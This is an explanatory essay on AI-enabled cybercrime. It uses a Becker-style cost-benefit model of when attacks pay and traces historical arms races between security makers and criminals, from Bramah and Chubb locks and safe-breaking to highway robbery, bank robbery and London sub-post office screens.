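# AI-enabled cybercrime and the history of security arms races with organised crime

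## What makes an attack worth attempting

AI-enabled cybercrime is crime against or through computer systems in which the offender uses artificial intelligence for part of the work, such as writing a fraudulent email or finding a flaw in a program. Offenders usually want money, and the offences (theft, fraud, extortion) are old, but AI is making many of them cheaper to commit. Defenders use AI as well, so each side is now adapting to the other with similar tools.

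Safe makers and burglars fought a contest of this kind in the nineteenth century, and car makers and car thieves fought another in the twentieth. Criminologists often compare such contests to an arms race, in which each side changes its methods in response to the other's and a protection that works now becomes less effective as offenders find ways round it. The Police Foundation's *Should retailers adapt to prevent shoplifting?* (2025) uses an image from biology, the Red Queen, named after the Lewis Carroll character in whose country people must run as fast as they can to stay in the same place.

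*Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2025) modelled cybersecurity as a game between a population of attackers and a population of defenders, in which more successful strategies spread. It found five possible equilibria, of which the most likely to last was the one where attackers keep attacking and defenders keep defending.

Defenders may do tolerably well even in an arms race that goes on indefinitely. This outcome is called containment, which means holding a type of crime at a level society can bear without ending it. The standard basis for the idea comes from the economist Gary Becker, who asked "how many offenses should be permitted" in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. In his account, society tries to minimise the total of the damage from crimes, the expense of catching and convicting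 offenders, and the burden of punishing them. Past some point, preventing one more crime costs more than the crime would have. In 1965, American governments already spent over $4 billion on police, criminal courts and corrections, and private buyers spent about $2 billion on alarms, guards, lawyers and the like.

### The attack condition

How much crime there is depends partly on how many people find it worth committing. In Becker's account a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. For crimes of gain, a short inequality captures most of this. An attack pays when

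b(1 − p) > c + qF

The take, b, is what the attacker gets from a successful attack. It can be much less than the victim loses, since victims also pay for lawyers and data recovery and lose days of business. The chance that defenders block the attempt is p, and c is what the attempt costs the attacker. The chance of punishment is q, and F is its severity, in money or its equivalent. The left side is what an attacker can expect to collect from one attempt, and the right side is its expected cost, including punishment.

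Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) derived the version without punishment, b(1 − p) > c, in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*. The punishment term comes from an older paper, *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, in which Schechter and Smith (2003) took the expected loot, subtracted the chance of conviction multiplied by the fine, and compared the result with the cost of finding a way in. They counted prison and confiscated loot as part of the fine. They also assumed that thieves do not stage attacks on which they expect to lose money. That is reasonable for thieves, but it leaves out terrorists and people who break into computers for the thrill.

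Defenders can make an attack unprofitable in four ways: by blocking more attempts, reducing the proceeds, raising the attacker's costs, or raising the expected punishment. A spam filter blocks attempts, and a bank that claws back a fraudulent transfer reduces the proceeds. Repairing the easiest flaws in a program raises attackers' costs by forcing them to look for harder ones.

The inequality multiplies the chance of punishment, q, by the severity of the sentence, F, so doubling either has the same effect. Judges and police have long believed that certainty deters more than severity. Becker showed that, on his assumptions, this is true only if offenders like risk, and the crime statistics he cited suggested that on balance they do. Punishment for cybercrime is rarely certain. Bashir and colleagues judge the chance of catching attackers to be low, because attackers can profit from stolen data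 across borders.

### A worked example

Suppose a successful attack brings in $10,000, each attempt costs $2,000, and nobody gets punished. Setting the sides of the inequality equal gives the break-even blocking rate, p = 1 − (c + qF)/b, which here is 80%. If defenders stop four attempts in five, the attacker expects to collect $2,000 per attempt, which only covers the cost, and has no financial reason to try.

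If a new tool cuts the cost of an attempt to $200, attackers would make an average profit of $1,800 per attempt at a blocking rate of 80%. To remove that profit by blocking alone, defenders would have to stop 98% of attempts, up from 80% before the tool.

| Situation | Take | Cost per attempt | Expected punishment | Attempts defenders must block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tool | $10,000 | $2,000 | $0 | 80% |
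| Cheaper attack | $10,000 | $200 | $0 | 98% |
| Cheaper attack, smaller take | $1,000 | $200 | $0 | 80% |
| Cheaper attack, some punishment | $10,000 | $200 | $1,800 | 80% |

The last two rows show how defenders can respond to a cheaper attack without becoming ten times better at blocking. They can cut the attacker's take to $1,000, or add $1,800 of expected punishment, such as an 18% chance of losing $10,000 or a 1.8% chance of losing $100,000. Either change brings the required blocking rate back to 80%.

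In practice, attacks can bring in far more than they cost. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) makes a similar calculation for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It compares a cost of $4,200 per attack with average payments of $170,404 to $312,493. If the share of victims who pay fell by half, to 28%, the attacker could still expect roughly $21,600 to $43,000 from each attack. To eliminate the profit, the share would have to fall to somewhere between 2.5% and 4.6%.

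Attackers may quit well before profit reaches zero because, as Becker's rule implies, they compare crime with their other options. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* likens the halved return to what the same person could earn as a software engineer in Europe. That comparison somewhat understates the income from crime, since a gang can attack more than once a year.

### Costs that many attacks share

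Much of the spending counted in c goes on things an attacker can reuse, and in software the main one is the exploit. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can abuse, and an exploit is a working method of abusing it. Thousands of organisations run the same programs, so one exploit may work against many of them.

In Schechter and Smith's model, each time a thief uses an exploit there is some chance that defenders notice how it works and repair the flaw everywhere. If that chance is 10%, the thief can expect about ten uses. An exploit that costs $2,000 to develop then costs $200 per attempt, the same fall as in the example above but without any new invention.

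An organisation may be worth attacking even if breaking into it would cost more than it has to steal, because the thief can spread the cost of an exploit over every organisation that runs the same software. Reusing an exploit also risks exposing it, which helps defenders. If they double the chance that each use exposes the exploit, they halve its value to the thief, even if they catch nobody and block no first attempt. Schechter and Smith concluded that victims who share information about attacks protect one another and make themselves less attractive targets.

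They distinguished this patient, one-by-one theft from automated theft, in which the thief hits as many systems as possible before a repair arrives. Automation multiplies the loot, but the thief cannot tailor the attack to get the most out of each victim, must make the same guesses about everyone's defences, and produces a burst of activity that is hard to hide.

### Cheap steps and scarce ones

A cybercrime is a chain of steps, and c is their total cost. Making a step cheaper matters only if that step was what limited the crime. Suppose stealing a password accounts for $20 of the $2,000 in the example. A tool that steals passwords for free barely raises the break-even blocking rate, from 80% to 80.2%. A tool that removes an $1,800 step raises the rate to 98%.

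Some limits on attacks are hard to remove by spending more money. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, studied theft from American consumers' bank accounts. Criminals were collecting hundreds of thousands of passwords but turned very few of them into cash. Federal rules cap a customer's liability at $50, and many banks waive even that, so banks make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

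The thief therefore needs a money mule, someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on by a method that can't be reversed. In Florêncio and Herley's example, $9,000 goes from the victim to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. The bank then discovers the fraud and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who loses $8,100. Mules are hard to recruit, and many can be used only once. Florêncio and Herley quote an estimate by the technology company Cisco that stolen credentials might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to 1.

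If that is even roughly right, free passwords would have changed almost nothing. The bottleneck was cashing out, which means turning stolen data, access or digital money into funds a criminal can spend. Underground market prices also suggest this. Sellers offered credentials with a face value of $10 million for $500, which makes little sense if the accounts were easy to empty. The study covers one kind of theft in one country, and other crimes have other bottlenecks, but the same reasoning applies to them.

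*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind (2025), defines a bottleneck as a stage of an attack that presents the attacker with significant hurdles. It argues that the main risk from advanced AI is that it will sharply reduce the time, money or skill that some stages have required. One of its examples is finding a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is publicly available, which can take an expert months. An AI system that writes better phishing emails and one that finds zero-days may both look impressive in a test, but how much either adds to crime depends on which step was holding the criminals back.

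### What happens after a defence works

Offenders blocked in their first choice may change their method, go to a similar target at another time or place, or switch to a different type of target. Ekblom (1999) describes this as displacement in *Can We Make Crime Prevention Adaptive by Learning from Other Evolutionary Struggles?*

Some protections are more likely than others to send attackers to another target. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures* (Schneier, 2005) discusses a newspaper columnist's distinction between measures that reduce a threat and measures that only shift it. The columnist's example of the first is a radio transmitter hidden in a car, which summons the police after a theft. Because no sticker advertises the transmitter, a thief cannot tell which cars have one, and stealing any car becomes riskier. A visible lock, by contrast, gives the thief a reason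 to choose another car.

Displacement, where blocked offenders turn to other targets, rarely makes prevention futile. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reviews of many prevention programmes found little or no displacement, and where it did occur it seldom cancelled the whole benefit. This fits the attack condition, since a second-choice target usually offers a smaller take or costs more to attack. It is less clear whether software attackers behave the same way, because someone with a working exploit can switch victims with little effort.

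The Center distinguishes displacement from adaptation, which is slower. In adaptation, offenders as a whole discover new weaknesses after a protection has been in place for a while, so a successful defence becomes one round of an arms race.

The offence–defence balance, a term from military studies, describes how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a simple illustration in which an invader needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, making the balance 3:1. The attack condition gives the blocking rate that defenders need, and the balance determines how much it costs them to reach it. Raising the rate from 80% to 98% may be cheap in some settings but ruinously expensive in others.

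Garfinkel and Dafoe stress that any such ratio applies only to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents, and that it can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border, for example, is worth far less than half as much as a complete one, because attackers can go round it. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) adds that people use "offense-defense balance" to refer to money spent, damage done, exposure to threats, or even the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that defining a single balance for all of cyberspace is feasible or even desirable. Estimates of what offensive operations cost differ by six orders of magnitude.

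### The argument from history

People who expect society to cope with AI-enabled cybercrime often appeal to the record of earlier crime. Their argument has five steps:

1. Cheaper or better criminal methods caused earlier crime waves.
2. Technical and social adaptation contained those waves.
3. AI-enabled cybercrime resembles them in the respects that mattered.
4. So adaptation will contain AI-enabled cybercrime as well.
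5. Containing it will enlarge the market for security.

The first two steps are the historical claims that attacks became worth attempting because c fell or b rose, and that defenders then used one or more of the four levers enough to reverse this. Step 3 is the comparison between that history and the present. It requires both that the attacker's costs have fallen again and that the levers that worked before, or equally good ones, are available now. Step 4 follows if the first three hold. Step 5 is the further claim that customers will pay security firms for the extra protection.

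## Locks, safes and burglars, 1780s to 1920s

The oldest well-documented arms race between a security industry and thieves began in Britain in the 1780s, and it is an early test of the claim that technical adaptation contained crime. Most locks at the time were warded, meaning that fixed pieces of metal inside them blocked any key not cut to pass round them. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) describes two ways thieves could defeat these locks. They could take a wax impression of the wards through the keyhole and cut a matching key, or they could reach past the wards with a simple hook and move the bolt. Locksmiths also worked from a small range of patterns, so many keys opened more than one lock.

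The next generation of locks had moving parts. In a lever lock, which developed from Barron's patent of 1778, the key has to raise several levers (also called tumblers), each to its own height, before the bolt can slide. The key to Joseph Bramah's lock, patented in 1785, pushes a ring of sliders inwards, each to a different depth, until a notch in every slider lines up with a fixed plate and the barrel can turn.

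Bramah warned the public in 1785 that thieves had found a way round every earlier invention for protecting property, and that no one inventor was likely to counter all their methods. "Modern depredation is reduced to a system," he wrote (quoted in Churchill, *Security and Visions of the Criminal*, 2016). Bramah was selling a lock himself, and his warning turned out to apply to it too. Once the lock was famous, somebody advertised that they could pick Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys, and succeeded almost every time.

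According to Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), an employee of Bramah's named Russell responded within days or weeks by cutting extra, shallower notches in the sliders. A picker who felt a slider catch could no longer tell whether it had caught in the right place. The change added nothing to the cost of the lock.

The Chubb firm's detector lock, patented in 1818, jammed if anyone raised a lever too high. A catch held the lever in place, and even the proper key would not open the lock, so the owner knew that someone had tried to get in. This made it harder for a thief to learn how to open the lock gradually over repeated visits. Owners at first needed a separate key to reset the lock, but they could reset later versions by turning the ordinary key backwards, according to Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock*.

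### The contests of 1851

A buyer cannot tell how good a lock is by looking at it, so makers staged public trials in which people tried to open their locks. In 1817 a mechanic failed to open a Bramah lock after a week of trying, and in 1824 a convict on a prison ship failed to open a Chubb lock after several weeks. Bramah's firm also kept a padlock in its London shop window and offered 200 guineas (£210) to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Churchill writes that by 1851 people had long considered both makers' locks permanently unpickable.

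Alfred Charles Hobbs, who had come to London to represent an American lock firm at the Great Exhibition, ended both reputations that summer. On 22 July, in front of witnesses, he opened a six-lever Chubb lock on the door of a Westminster strong room in 25 minutes, then relocked it in seven. The Bramah padlock had 18 sliders and took him 51 hours, spread over 16 days. Three arbitrators ruled that he had picked it fairly and awarded him the 200 guineas.

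Hobbs used what locksmiths called the tentative method. The picker applies steady pressure to the bolt, as if to open it. Because no lock is made perfectly, one lever takes most of the pressure and feels stiffer than the others. The picker moves that lever until it comes free and another stiffens, then repeats the process until the bolt slides back. Hobbs never set off the detector in the Chubb lock.

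This method removes most of the protection that a large number of combinations appears to give. If a lock has six levers, each with ten possible heights, trying every combination takes up to a million attempts, but someone who can set the levers one at a time needs only about sixty. In *Protection from fire and thieves* (1875), George Hayter Chubb, of the lock-making family, still wrote that a three-inch Chubb drawer lock could have 2,592,000 variations. That many variations made it unlikely that a thief carrying a bag of keys would have one that fitted, but gave much less protection against a picker like Hobbs.

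Bramah's firm protested that nobody had watched Hobbs at work and that he had screwed apparatus to the wood around the lock. The padlock was also about forty years old. When the firm took the padlock apart, it found iron sliders where it now used steel, and a keyhole three times larger than it should have been. The Exhibition's jury doubted that picking a lock under such favourable conditions proved it insecure. These objections are reasonable, because Hobbs had 16 days alone with the lock and few burglars would have that long.

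The makers changed their designs anyway. Chubb added teeth and notches that locked together when anyone put steady pressure on the bolt. Other inventors added more false notches, or fitted a revolving guard behind the keyhole to stop a picker from inserting several tools at once.

Some people thought Hobbs should have kept quiet, and *The Times* worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong class of person. Hobbs and Dodd replied that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more about it than honest people could teach them. They thought secrecy mainly kept the owners of bad locks from finding out that their locks were bad. Two years after the contests, a Wolverhampton newspaper reported that no thief had yet carried out a robbery by picking a Chubb lock. The paper was loyal to a local manufacturer, but George Price, a rival safe-maker, made numerous enquiries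 and also found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock.

### From picking locks to breaking safes

Publishing the lock-picking method may have done little harm because thieves had easier ways in. In the 1860s Price looked at 36 recent safe-breakings and found that only two involved picking the lock. As locks improved, burglars attacked the key, the door or the floor instead, which is displacement within a single crime.

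In 1855, thieves stole £12,000 in gold from a South-Eastern Railway train by copying the keys to its safes. The safes had Chubb locks, and one of the thieves, Edward Agar, thought the job impossible without copies. A railway clerk let the gang take an impression of one key, and they took an impression of the other when staff left an office unattended. Agar then rode in the guard's van seven or eight times, filing the copies until they fitted. The scheme took a year, and Agar had £3,000 of his own to draw on. Good locks had made the theft much slower and more expensive, but the attack condition was still met because £12,000 was enough to make it worthwhile.

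Burglars also exploited police routine. London warehouses often had a padlock across the outer keyhole, which a constable could check at a glance. Burglars removed these padlocks, cut out the works and put back the empty shells, which they could open on a later night. After a convict explained the scheme, police found 27 hollow padlocks in use in the City of London. Makers responded with a padlock that nobody could repair once it had been forced.

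Burglars also began attacking the safe itself. From the 1850s they drilled through the door to destroy the lock so that the handle would turn. Makers fitted hard steel plates behind the iron, and John Chubb filled small holes in the back of the door with hard steel screws that broke any drill that touched them. Scientific American reported in *Scientific Burglary* (1858) that a version of this protection could be added to safes already in use. Some burglars packed gunpowder into the lock, but the noise was likely to give them away, and makers strengthened the locks of better safes to survive the blast.

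The contests probably slowed the improvement of safes. They usually exposed only the keyhole and ruled out force, and Churchill argues that this led makers to concentrate on locks and neglect the box around them. The weakness became obvious in February 1865, when a gang robbed John Walker's jewellery shop in Cornhill, in the City of London. Walker had taken more care than most. The Spectator described iron shutters with peepholes for the police, a gaslight meant to burn all night, and mirrors placed to give a view of the safe.

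The thieves had studied Walker's habits for seven weeks. They hid upstairs on a Saturday evening and came up into the shop through the floor, which was not protected with iron. Lookouts signalled when a constable approached, which happened every nine minutes. The gang left the lock alone and hammered small steel wedges into the gap round the safe door, using thicker and thicker ones until the gap was wide enough for a crowbar.

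The burglars needed time above all, and they had 36 hours while the building was empty. Getting into the shop took them 21 hours. In *The Politics of Security in Liberal Society*, Churchill links this kind of exposure to more owners having moved away from their shops and relying at night on the police and on branded locks and safes.

Safe makers responded to the wedge with tighter doors, recessed edges and hooked bolts that gripped the frame. George Chubb counted 28 British patents for safes in the 64 years before 1865 and 122 in the nine years after it. He thought only about one in six ever came into use, and many of those repeated earlier ideas without their inventors knowing it, so the count overstates the progress. Walker sued the company that had made his safe and sold it as thief-proof, and lost.

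By the end of the 19th century, burglars were turning to nitroglycerine, a liquid explosive, and thermite, a powder that burns hot enough to melt steel. In *Safe-Crackers Pit Cunning Against Makers*, a 1928 article in the British newspaper The Observer, a safe-maker described the later contest between burglars and makers. Hard steel resists drilling but can shatter, while soft steel is easier to drill but less likely to shatter, so makers welded layers of the two together. To counter explosives, they also fitted a second set of stronger bolts, which the explosion released.

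The oxyacetylene torch was harder to defend against. It heats steel with a flame, then burns the metal away with a jet of oxygen. Burglars had hardly used it before the First World War, but by 1928 even small engineering shops owned one, so burglars could use a tool that industry had already developed and made cheap. Safe makers responded by putting a layer of cement between steel plates, which they said stopped the heat from concentrating in one place. The torch was also awkward for burglars because it needed gas cylinders about four feet high and gave off a brilliant white light. That winter, one burglar used a torch in a Bond Street jeweller's, where the shop lights were already on and masked the glare, and took £4,000.

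### The time lock

A combination lock has no key to steal or copy, but someone has to know the combination. By the 1870s American safes had become good enough that most burglars could not open them before morning, according to *A brief history of the time lock industry*, published on a collector's website. Robbers began instead to kidnap bankers and shopkeepers, march them to the safe at night and make them open it, sometimes under torture.

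The time lock, a clockwork device inside the door, blocked the bolts until a set hour, even if someone entered the correct combination. This removed the gain from kidnapping a cashier at midnight, which in the attack condition means cutting b, the take. The time lock did not strengthen the steel, and it could not prevent an armed robbery during opening hours.

Amos Holbrook had installed a working time lock in a Massachusetts bank by 1858, but he sold fewer than a dozen. Sargent and Greenleaf succeeded with a model launched in 1874 at about $400, which could be as much as the safe itself cost. Customers also paid around $10 a year for inspection, and $5 more for insurance against being locked out. Bankers were clearly willing to pay for the device, but the collector's history has no count of kidnappings before and after it was introduced, so how many it prevented is unknown.

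Buyers paid more than they would have in a competitive market. Sargent and Greenleaf and its main rival, Yale, used patent lawsuits to drive out smaller firms, and in 1877 agreed to divide the market and fix prices. In 1885 Yale was paying its supplier $50 for a model it had introduced at about $400. The Supreme Court struck down the two firms' patent arrangement in 1889, by which time most of their competitors had gone.

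### From "unbreakable" to fifteen minutes

Makers kept advertising perfect security long after Hobbs had embarrassed them. Price promised that owners of his bank lock could "bid defiance to all the thieves and burglars in Christendom". But the idea that locks needed continual improvement was spreading, and by 1875 George Chubb was telling customers that no safe could be utterly impregnable.

Modern safe ratings go further and put a number on the protection. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, explains that they compare safes by how long it takes to get in, what tools the attacker needs and how much evidence the attack leaves. The main American ratings for commercial safes come from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing organisation. These are some of the classes that UL (2009) listed in its standard for burglary-resistant safes:

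| Class | What the testers may use | Time | Part of the safe attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Tools | 15 minutes | Door and front |
| TRTL-30 | Tools and torch | 30 minutes | Door and front |
| TRTL-60X6 | Tools and torch | 60 minutes | Door and body |
| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, torch and explosives | 60 minutes | Door and body |

A safe passes the TL-15 test if two skilled attackers cannot open the door or make a six-square-inch hole within 15 minutes, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. Only time spent using tools counts toward the 15 minutes.

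A promise of fifteen minutes' resistance is modest, but a buyer can use it. A shopkeeper who knows that guards will respond to an alarm in ten minutes can choose a safe that should hold out for longer. The word "unbreakable" does not help with that choice. Walker could not have learned from it that his safe was poorly suited to a building left empty from Saturday to Monday, even with a constable passing every nine minutes.

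Blaze regards the rated times as guidelines, useful mainly for comparing one safe with another, and not as guarantees. He points out that a better tool, invented after the test, could make a safe much quicker to open. But burglars will often be slower than the testers, who have good equipment and laboratory conditions. Some American government containers are rated at zero minutes against forced entry, yet opening one in the field may take an hour or more.

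A combination lock can have far fewer usable combinations than its dial suggests. A dial with 100 marks and a three-number code appears to offer 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, combinations. But many locks accept a number that is slightly off, which can leave only 40 distinct positions and 64,000 combinations. Restrictions on the last number reduce that to 51,200. If the owner also follows a typical manufacturer's advice to choose a random-looking code, 22,330 remain. A motorised dialling machine can try all the usable codes on most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend.

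Some safes also have relockers, extra bolts that drop into place when the safe is attacked. On mass-produced models, a burglar can learn where the relockers are and avoid them. In some expensive safes, their positions vary randomly from safe to safe, so what a burglar learns from one is less useful against the next.

### The "scientific" burglar and the market for security

Much of what historians know about this contest comes from people who sold locks. Churchill worked mainly from the scrapbooks of the Chubb company, which fill 64 volumes up to 1914. He read 19 of them in full and the rest more quickly. The firm chose what to keep, and the newspaper cuttings mostly concern crimes involving particular locks or safes, so Churchill does not use them to estimate how much burglary there was or how it changed.

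The scrapbooks do show how makers described criminals. Their advertisements dwelt on clever, "scientific" thieves who still could not open the advertiser's latest model. Makers had a commercial reason to describe burglars as skilled engineers, because this helped to sell the most advanced product, whereas a warning that burglary was increasing might sell anybody's locks, including the cheap ones.

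Churchill cautions against concluding that the industry invented the scientific burglar. Many advertisements hardly mentioned criminals, and many appeared in trade papers for builders and architects. Chubb spent a little over £1,600 on advertising in 1880, when the biggest advertisers, makers of patent medicines, each spent up to £100,000 a year. Churchill gives more weight to the locks and safes themselves. Journalists judged a burglar's skill by the quality of the safe he had opened, and detectives had their own reasons to make their opponents sound formidable.

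Few real burglars fitted the description. In 1906 the *Daily Mail* reported on "scientific burglars" who used chemicals to open safes, but the thieves in its latest case had climbed through a ground-floor window. Police in the City of London found 8,065 premises open or otherwise insecure between 1871 and 1873. Cheap warded locks remained common throughout the nineteenth century, especially in homes. The arms race at the top of the market did little to protect households that had poor locks or left their windows open.

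George Chubb put the losses from successful large burglaries in Great Britain at about £52,000 over eleven years, when a single London bank might keep more than £6 million in its strong room. He called his statistics imperfect and acknowledged that many burglaries never reached the newspapers. The figures suggest that thieves seldom got at the largest stores of wealth, but without a comparable count from before safes improved, they cannot show how much of this was due to better safes.

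Chubb's sales roughly doubled from 1850–51 to 1860–61, even though Hobbs had publicly picked its lock. Churchill thinks lock-picking contests encouraged owners to replace old locks with newer models, though a stronger economy also helped.

Demand for newer kinds of protection took longer to develop, but by the late nineteenth century firms were selling burglar alarms, safe-deposit boxes and burglary insurance as well as locks. *Burglary Insurance and the Culture of Fear in Britain* (Moss, 2011) found that from 1889 insurers played on the fear of burglary to win customers, but wrote contracts that protected themselves against careless householders and fraudulent claims. By the early twentieth century some policies required householders to fit particular brands of lock, which could create customers for lock-makers.

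Even so, Churchill tentatively suggests that the market for these newer products and for burglary insurance stayed fairly small until at least the 1920s, though good data are lacking. By the 1990s the British security market was worth more than £1.2 billion, according to UKRI's *Security for sale in modern Britain*. If the early market was as small as it seems, more than a century passed between Bramah's warning and the growth of a large security industry.

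## How robbery and car theft were reduced, 1800s to 2020s

A good lock offers limited protection against robbers, who take property from people by force or threat. Highway robbery died out in England as robbers became easier to catch and travellers less profitable to rob, without any great improvement in locks or strongboxes.

### The end of the highwayman

Mounted robbers were most common on English roads between about 1660 and 1714. The main roads out of London crossed empty heaths, and parish constables were almost useless against a man on a fast horse. The danger lasted well into the eighteenth century, and in 1774 highwaymen robbed the prime minister, Lord North. Mounted robbery was rare after about 1815, and the last recorded case was in 1831. In *Living Picture of London, for 1828*, a guide for visitors, Bee expected most readers to find the subject trivial and could recall only about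 four highwaymen since an attack on police officers at Hounslow some years earlier.

Harsher sentences cannot explain the decline, because robbery with violence already carried the death penalty. At the end of the seventeenth century, Parliament also tried to make capture more likely by offering up to £40 for catching a highway robber and immunity to robbers who informed on their accomplices. Immunity brought steady results, according to the London Review of Books' *Outlaws and Highwaymen*, a review of Gillian Spraggs's history of English robbers. Still, highwaymen kept working for another hundred years.

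Better policing is one explanation for the disappearance of highway robbers. The Bow Street magistrates in London set up a mounted patrol of eight men in 1763 with a £600 government grant, but the government withdrew the money a year later and the patrol did not return until 1805. The patrol could be effective. Bee describes a young commercial traveller who lost his employer's money at Doncaster races and held up some people on Finchley Common to replace it. The patrol chased him as far as Kentish Town and caught him. France had a disciplined mounted police force throughout the eighteenth century, and its country roads were generally safer than England's.

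The timing fits less well, because by some accounts English highway robbery fell sharply after 1773, three decades before the permanent patrol. The railways also came too late to explain the fall. An act of 1773 encouraged landowners to enclose open land, and the new walls kept an escaping rider on the road. Turnpikes, roads with gates where travellers paid a toll, also made it harder to get away unseen. England and Wales had nearly 8,000 toll gates at the peak in the 1830s, but turnpikes made up little more than a sixth of the public road network, so a robber could often avoid them.

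Travellers also began to carry banknotes and cheques, which were harder for a thief to spend than gold coins. The owner of a stolen banknote could report its number, and a cheque was difficult for a stranger to cash. Some highwaymen could still profit from stolen paper because they knew people who would take bills of exchange, an earlier kind of paper payment. The London Review of Books attributes the decline in highway robbery to both improved policing and safer ways of sending money.

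These changes overlapped, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Patrols, gates and walls made capture more likely, which raised the expected punishment, while paper money reduced the proceeds. Footpads, who robbed on foot, outlasted the mounted robbers, so some robbery changed form instead of ending.

### Bank robbery and the getaway car

In the 1920s and early 1930s, cars gave American bank robbers a cheap and fast way to escape. A gang with a good car could rob a small-town bank and cross the state line before the local police had organised a chase, and the police had little authority in the next state. The car therefore reduced both the cost of a robbery and the chance of punishment.

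The police responded with radio, which let a dispatcher direct cars that were already on the road. In 1934 Congress made it a federal crime to rob a national bank, so federal agents could follow a gang from state to state. Both measures raised the chance of punishment, but they arrived within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

Neither ended bank robbery. The FBI counted 7,991 robberies, burglaries and larcenies at American banks in 1998 (*Bank Crime Statistics (BCS)*, 1999). *Summary and Interpretation of Bank Crime Statistics, 2001* (Erickson and Balzer, 2003) gives 8,496 robberies for 2001. The total then fell to 7,272 in 2006 and 6,105 in 2008 (Claims Journal, 2009). The latest FBI count given by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, is 1,740 for 2022, about 80% below the 2001 figure. The 2001 figure covers only robberies, but this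 hardly affects the comparison, because robberies made up 1,617 of the 1,645 bank crimes in the last quarter of 2008.

Modern American bank robbers are seldom heavily armed gangs. According to the security company Pinkerton, 58% of robberies between 2019 and 2023 involved a demand note and only 14% involved a firearm. Pinkerton also reports that police identify 52% of robbers. The company sells protection, and its page gives inconsistent figures (both 150 robberies a month and 18,000 a year), but if the 52% is roughly right, bank robbers are much more likely to be punished than most thieves.

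### What a British bank robber earned

The economists Barry Reilly, Neil Rickman and Robert Witt obtained confidential records of 364 raids on British banks between 2005 and 2008. The average raid brought in £20,331, and a third of raids brought in nothing, according to the University of Sussex's *Robbing banks does pay* (2012). With an average of 1.6 robbers per raid, each person's share was £12,707, less than six months' average pay. Carrying a gun added about £10,300 to the haul. Each extra robber added £9,033 but reduced each person's share.

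Scientific American's *Moot Loot* reported that about one raid in five ended in capture. At that rate, a robber has a 59% chance of arrest by the fourth raid. If a raid would gain a robber £12,707 and carries a 20% chance of capture, the attack condition roughly implies that it is not worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than about £63,500 to avoid the sentence. Three years in prison would cost someone on an average wage more than that in lost pay alone, although many robbers would not otherwise have earned an average wage.

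The banks did not achieve this by fortifying their branches. Only 12% of British branches had fast-rising screens, which separate the cashier from the robber at the push of a button. The screens reduced the chance of a successful raid by a third, but cost about £4,500 per cashier. Robbers hit about one branch in 100 each year, so the expected loss was around £200 per branch a year, and a screen would have saved perhaps a third of that. The £200 excludes the fear and injury that staff suffered in raids, which the banks did not fully pay for.

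The main deterrents in the British figures are therefore the small take and the high chance of capture. Time locks on safes help keep the take small.

Giovanni Mastrobuoni, an economist who also studies bank robbery, objected that averages hide a small group of professionals who plan carefully and probably took most of the money. He also doubted the estimate for screens, because careless robbers may rob branches with screens while professionals avoid them. Some of the difference in success would then be due to the robbers rather than the screens.

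### Screens in London post offices

Other organisations relied on stronger barriers. In sub-post offices, which are small British post offices usually inside a newsagent's or another shop, a screen separates the staff from the public. In 1968 a minister told Parliament that robbers had not attacked seven sub-post offices with experimental screens for over two years (Hansard, 1968). By the early 1980s, however, robbers were breaking through screens with sledgehammers, and robberies of London sub-post offices rose from 70 in 1980 to 266 in 1982, about half of them unsuccessful.

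Between October 1981 and March 1985 the Post Office strengthened the screens in nearly all of its 1,300 London sub-post offices and trained the people who ran them. Robberies fell to 121 in 1985. Almost every office got a better screen, which left no untreated group for comparison, so *Preventing Robberies at Sub-Post Offices* (Ekblom, 1987) makes three estimates of the programme's effect, each with a different assumption about how far robberies would have fallen anyway.

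| Assumed trend without the new security | Successful robberies prevented per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies stay at their peak | 107 | 64% |
| They fall as much as robberies of other London businesses | 87 | 59% |
| They fall as much as attacks on people outside the screen | 7 | 10% |

Ekblom thought the first estimate was too high, because the police were running major operations against post office robbers at the time. The last estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out robbers who may have heard that security had improved and given up on sub-post offices altogether, including attacks that the screen could not have stopped. Ekblom's best guess was a cut of somewhat more than a third, or about 45 successful robberies a year.

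Once inside, many robbers who could no longer smash through the screens threatened the staff with a gun instead. Two-thirds of those who attacked the screen had already been carrying guns, and in some cases the change of tactics meant little more than pointing a shotgun at the staff instead of hitting the screen with it. More than twice as many of these threats failed as succeeded. Staff set off the alarm during 150 attacks in 1985 and 1986, and the robbers carried on in only 11 of them. Some robbers were plainly not professionals. One fled when told that the post office counter was closed, and another fled when the handle of the safe came off in his hand.

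Some robbery may also have shifted to the vans that delivered cash. Raids on deliveries rose to 42 a year, of which 32 succeeded. But the rise seems to have begun before the Post Office improved its screens, and robberies of other firms' cash in transit also rose. Post Office investigators thought different gangs were partly responsible for these raids, which needed planning and good timing.

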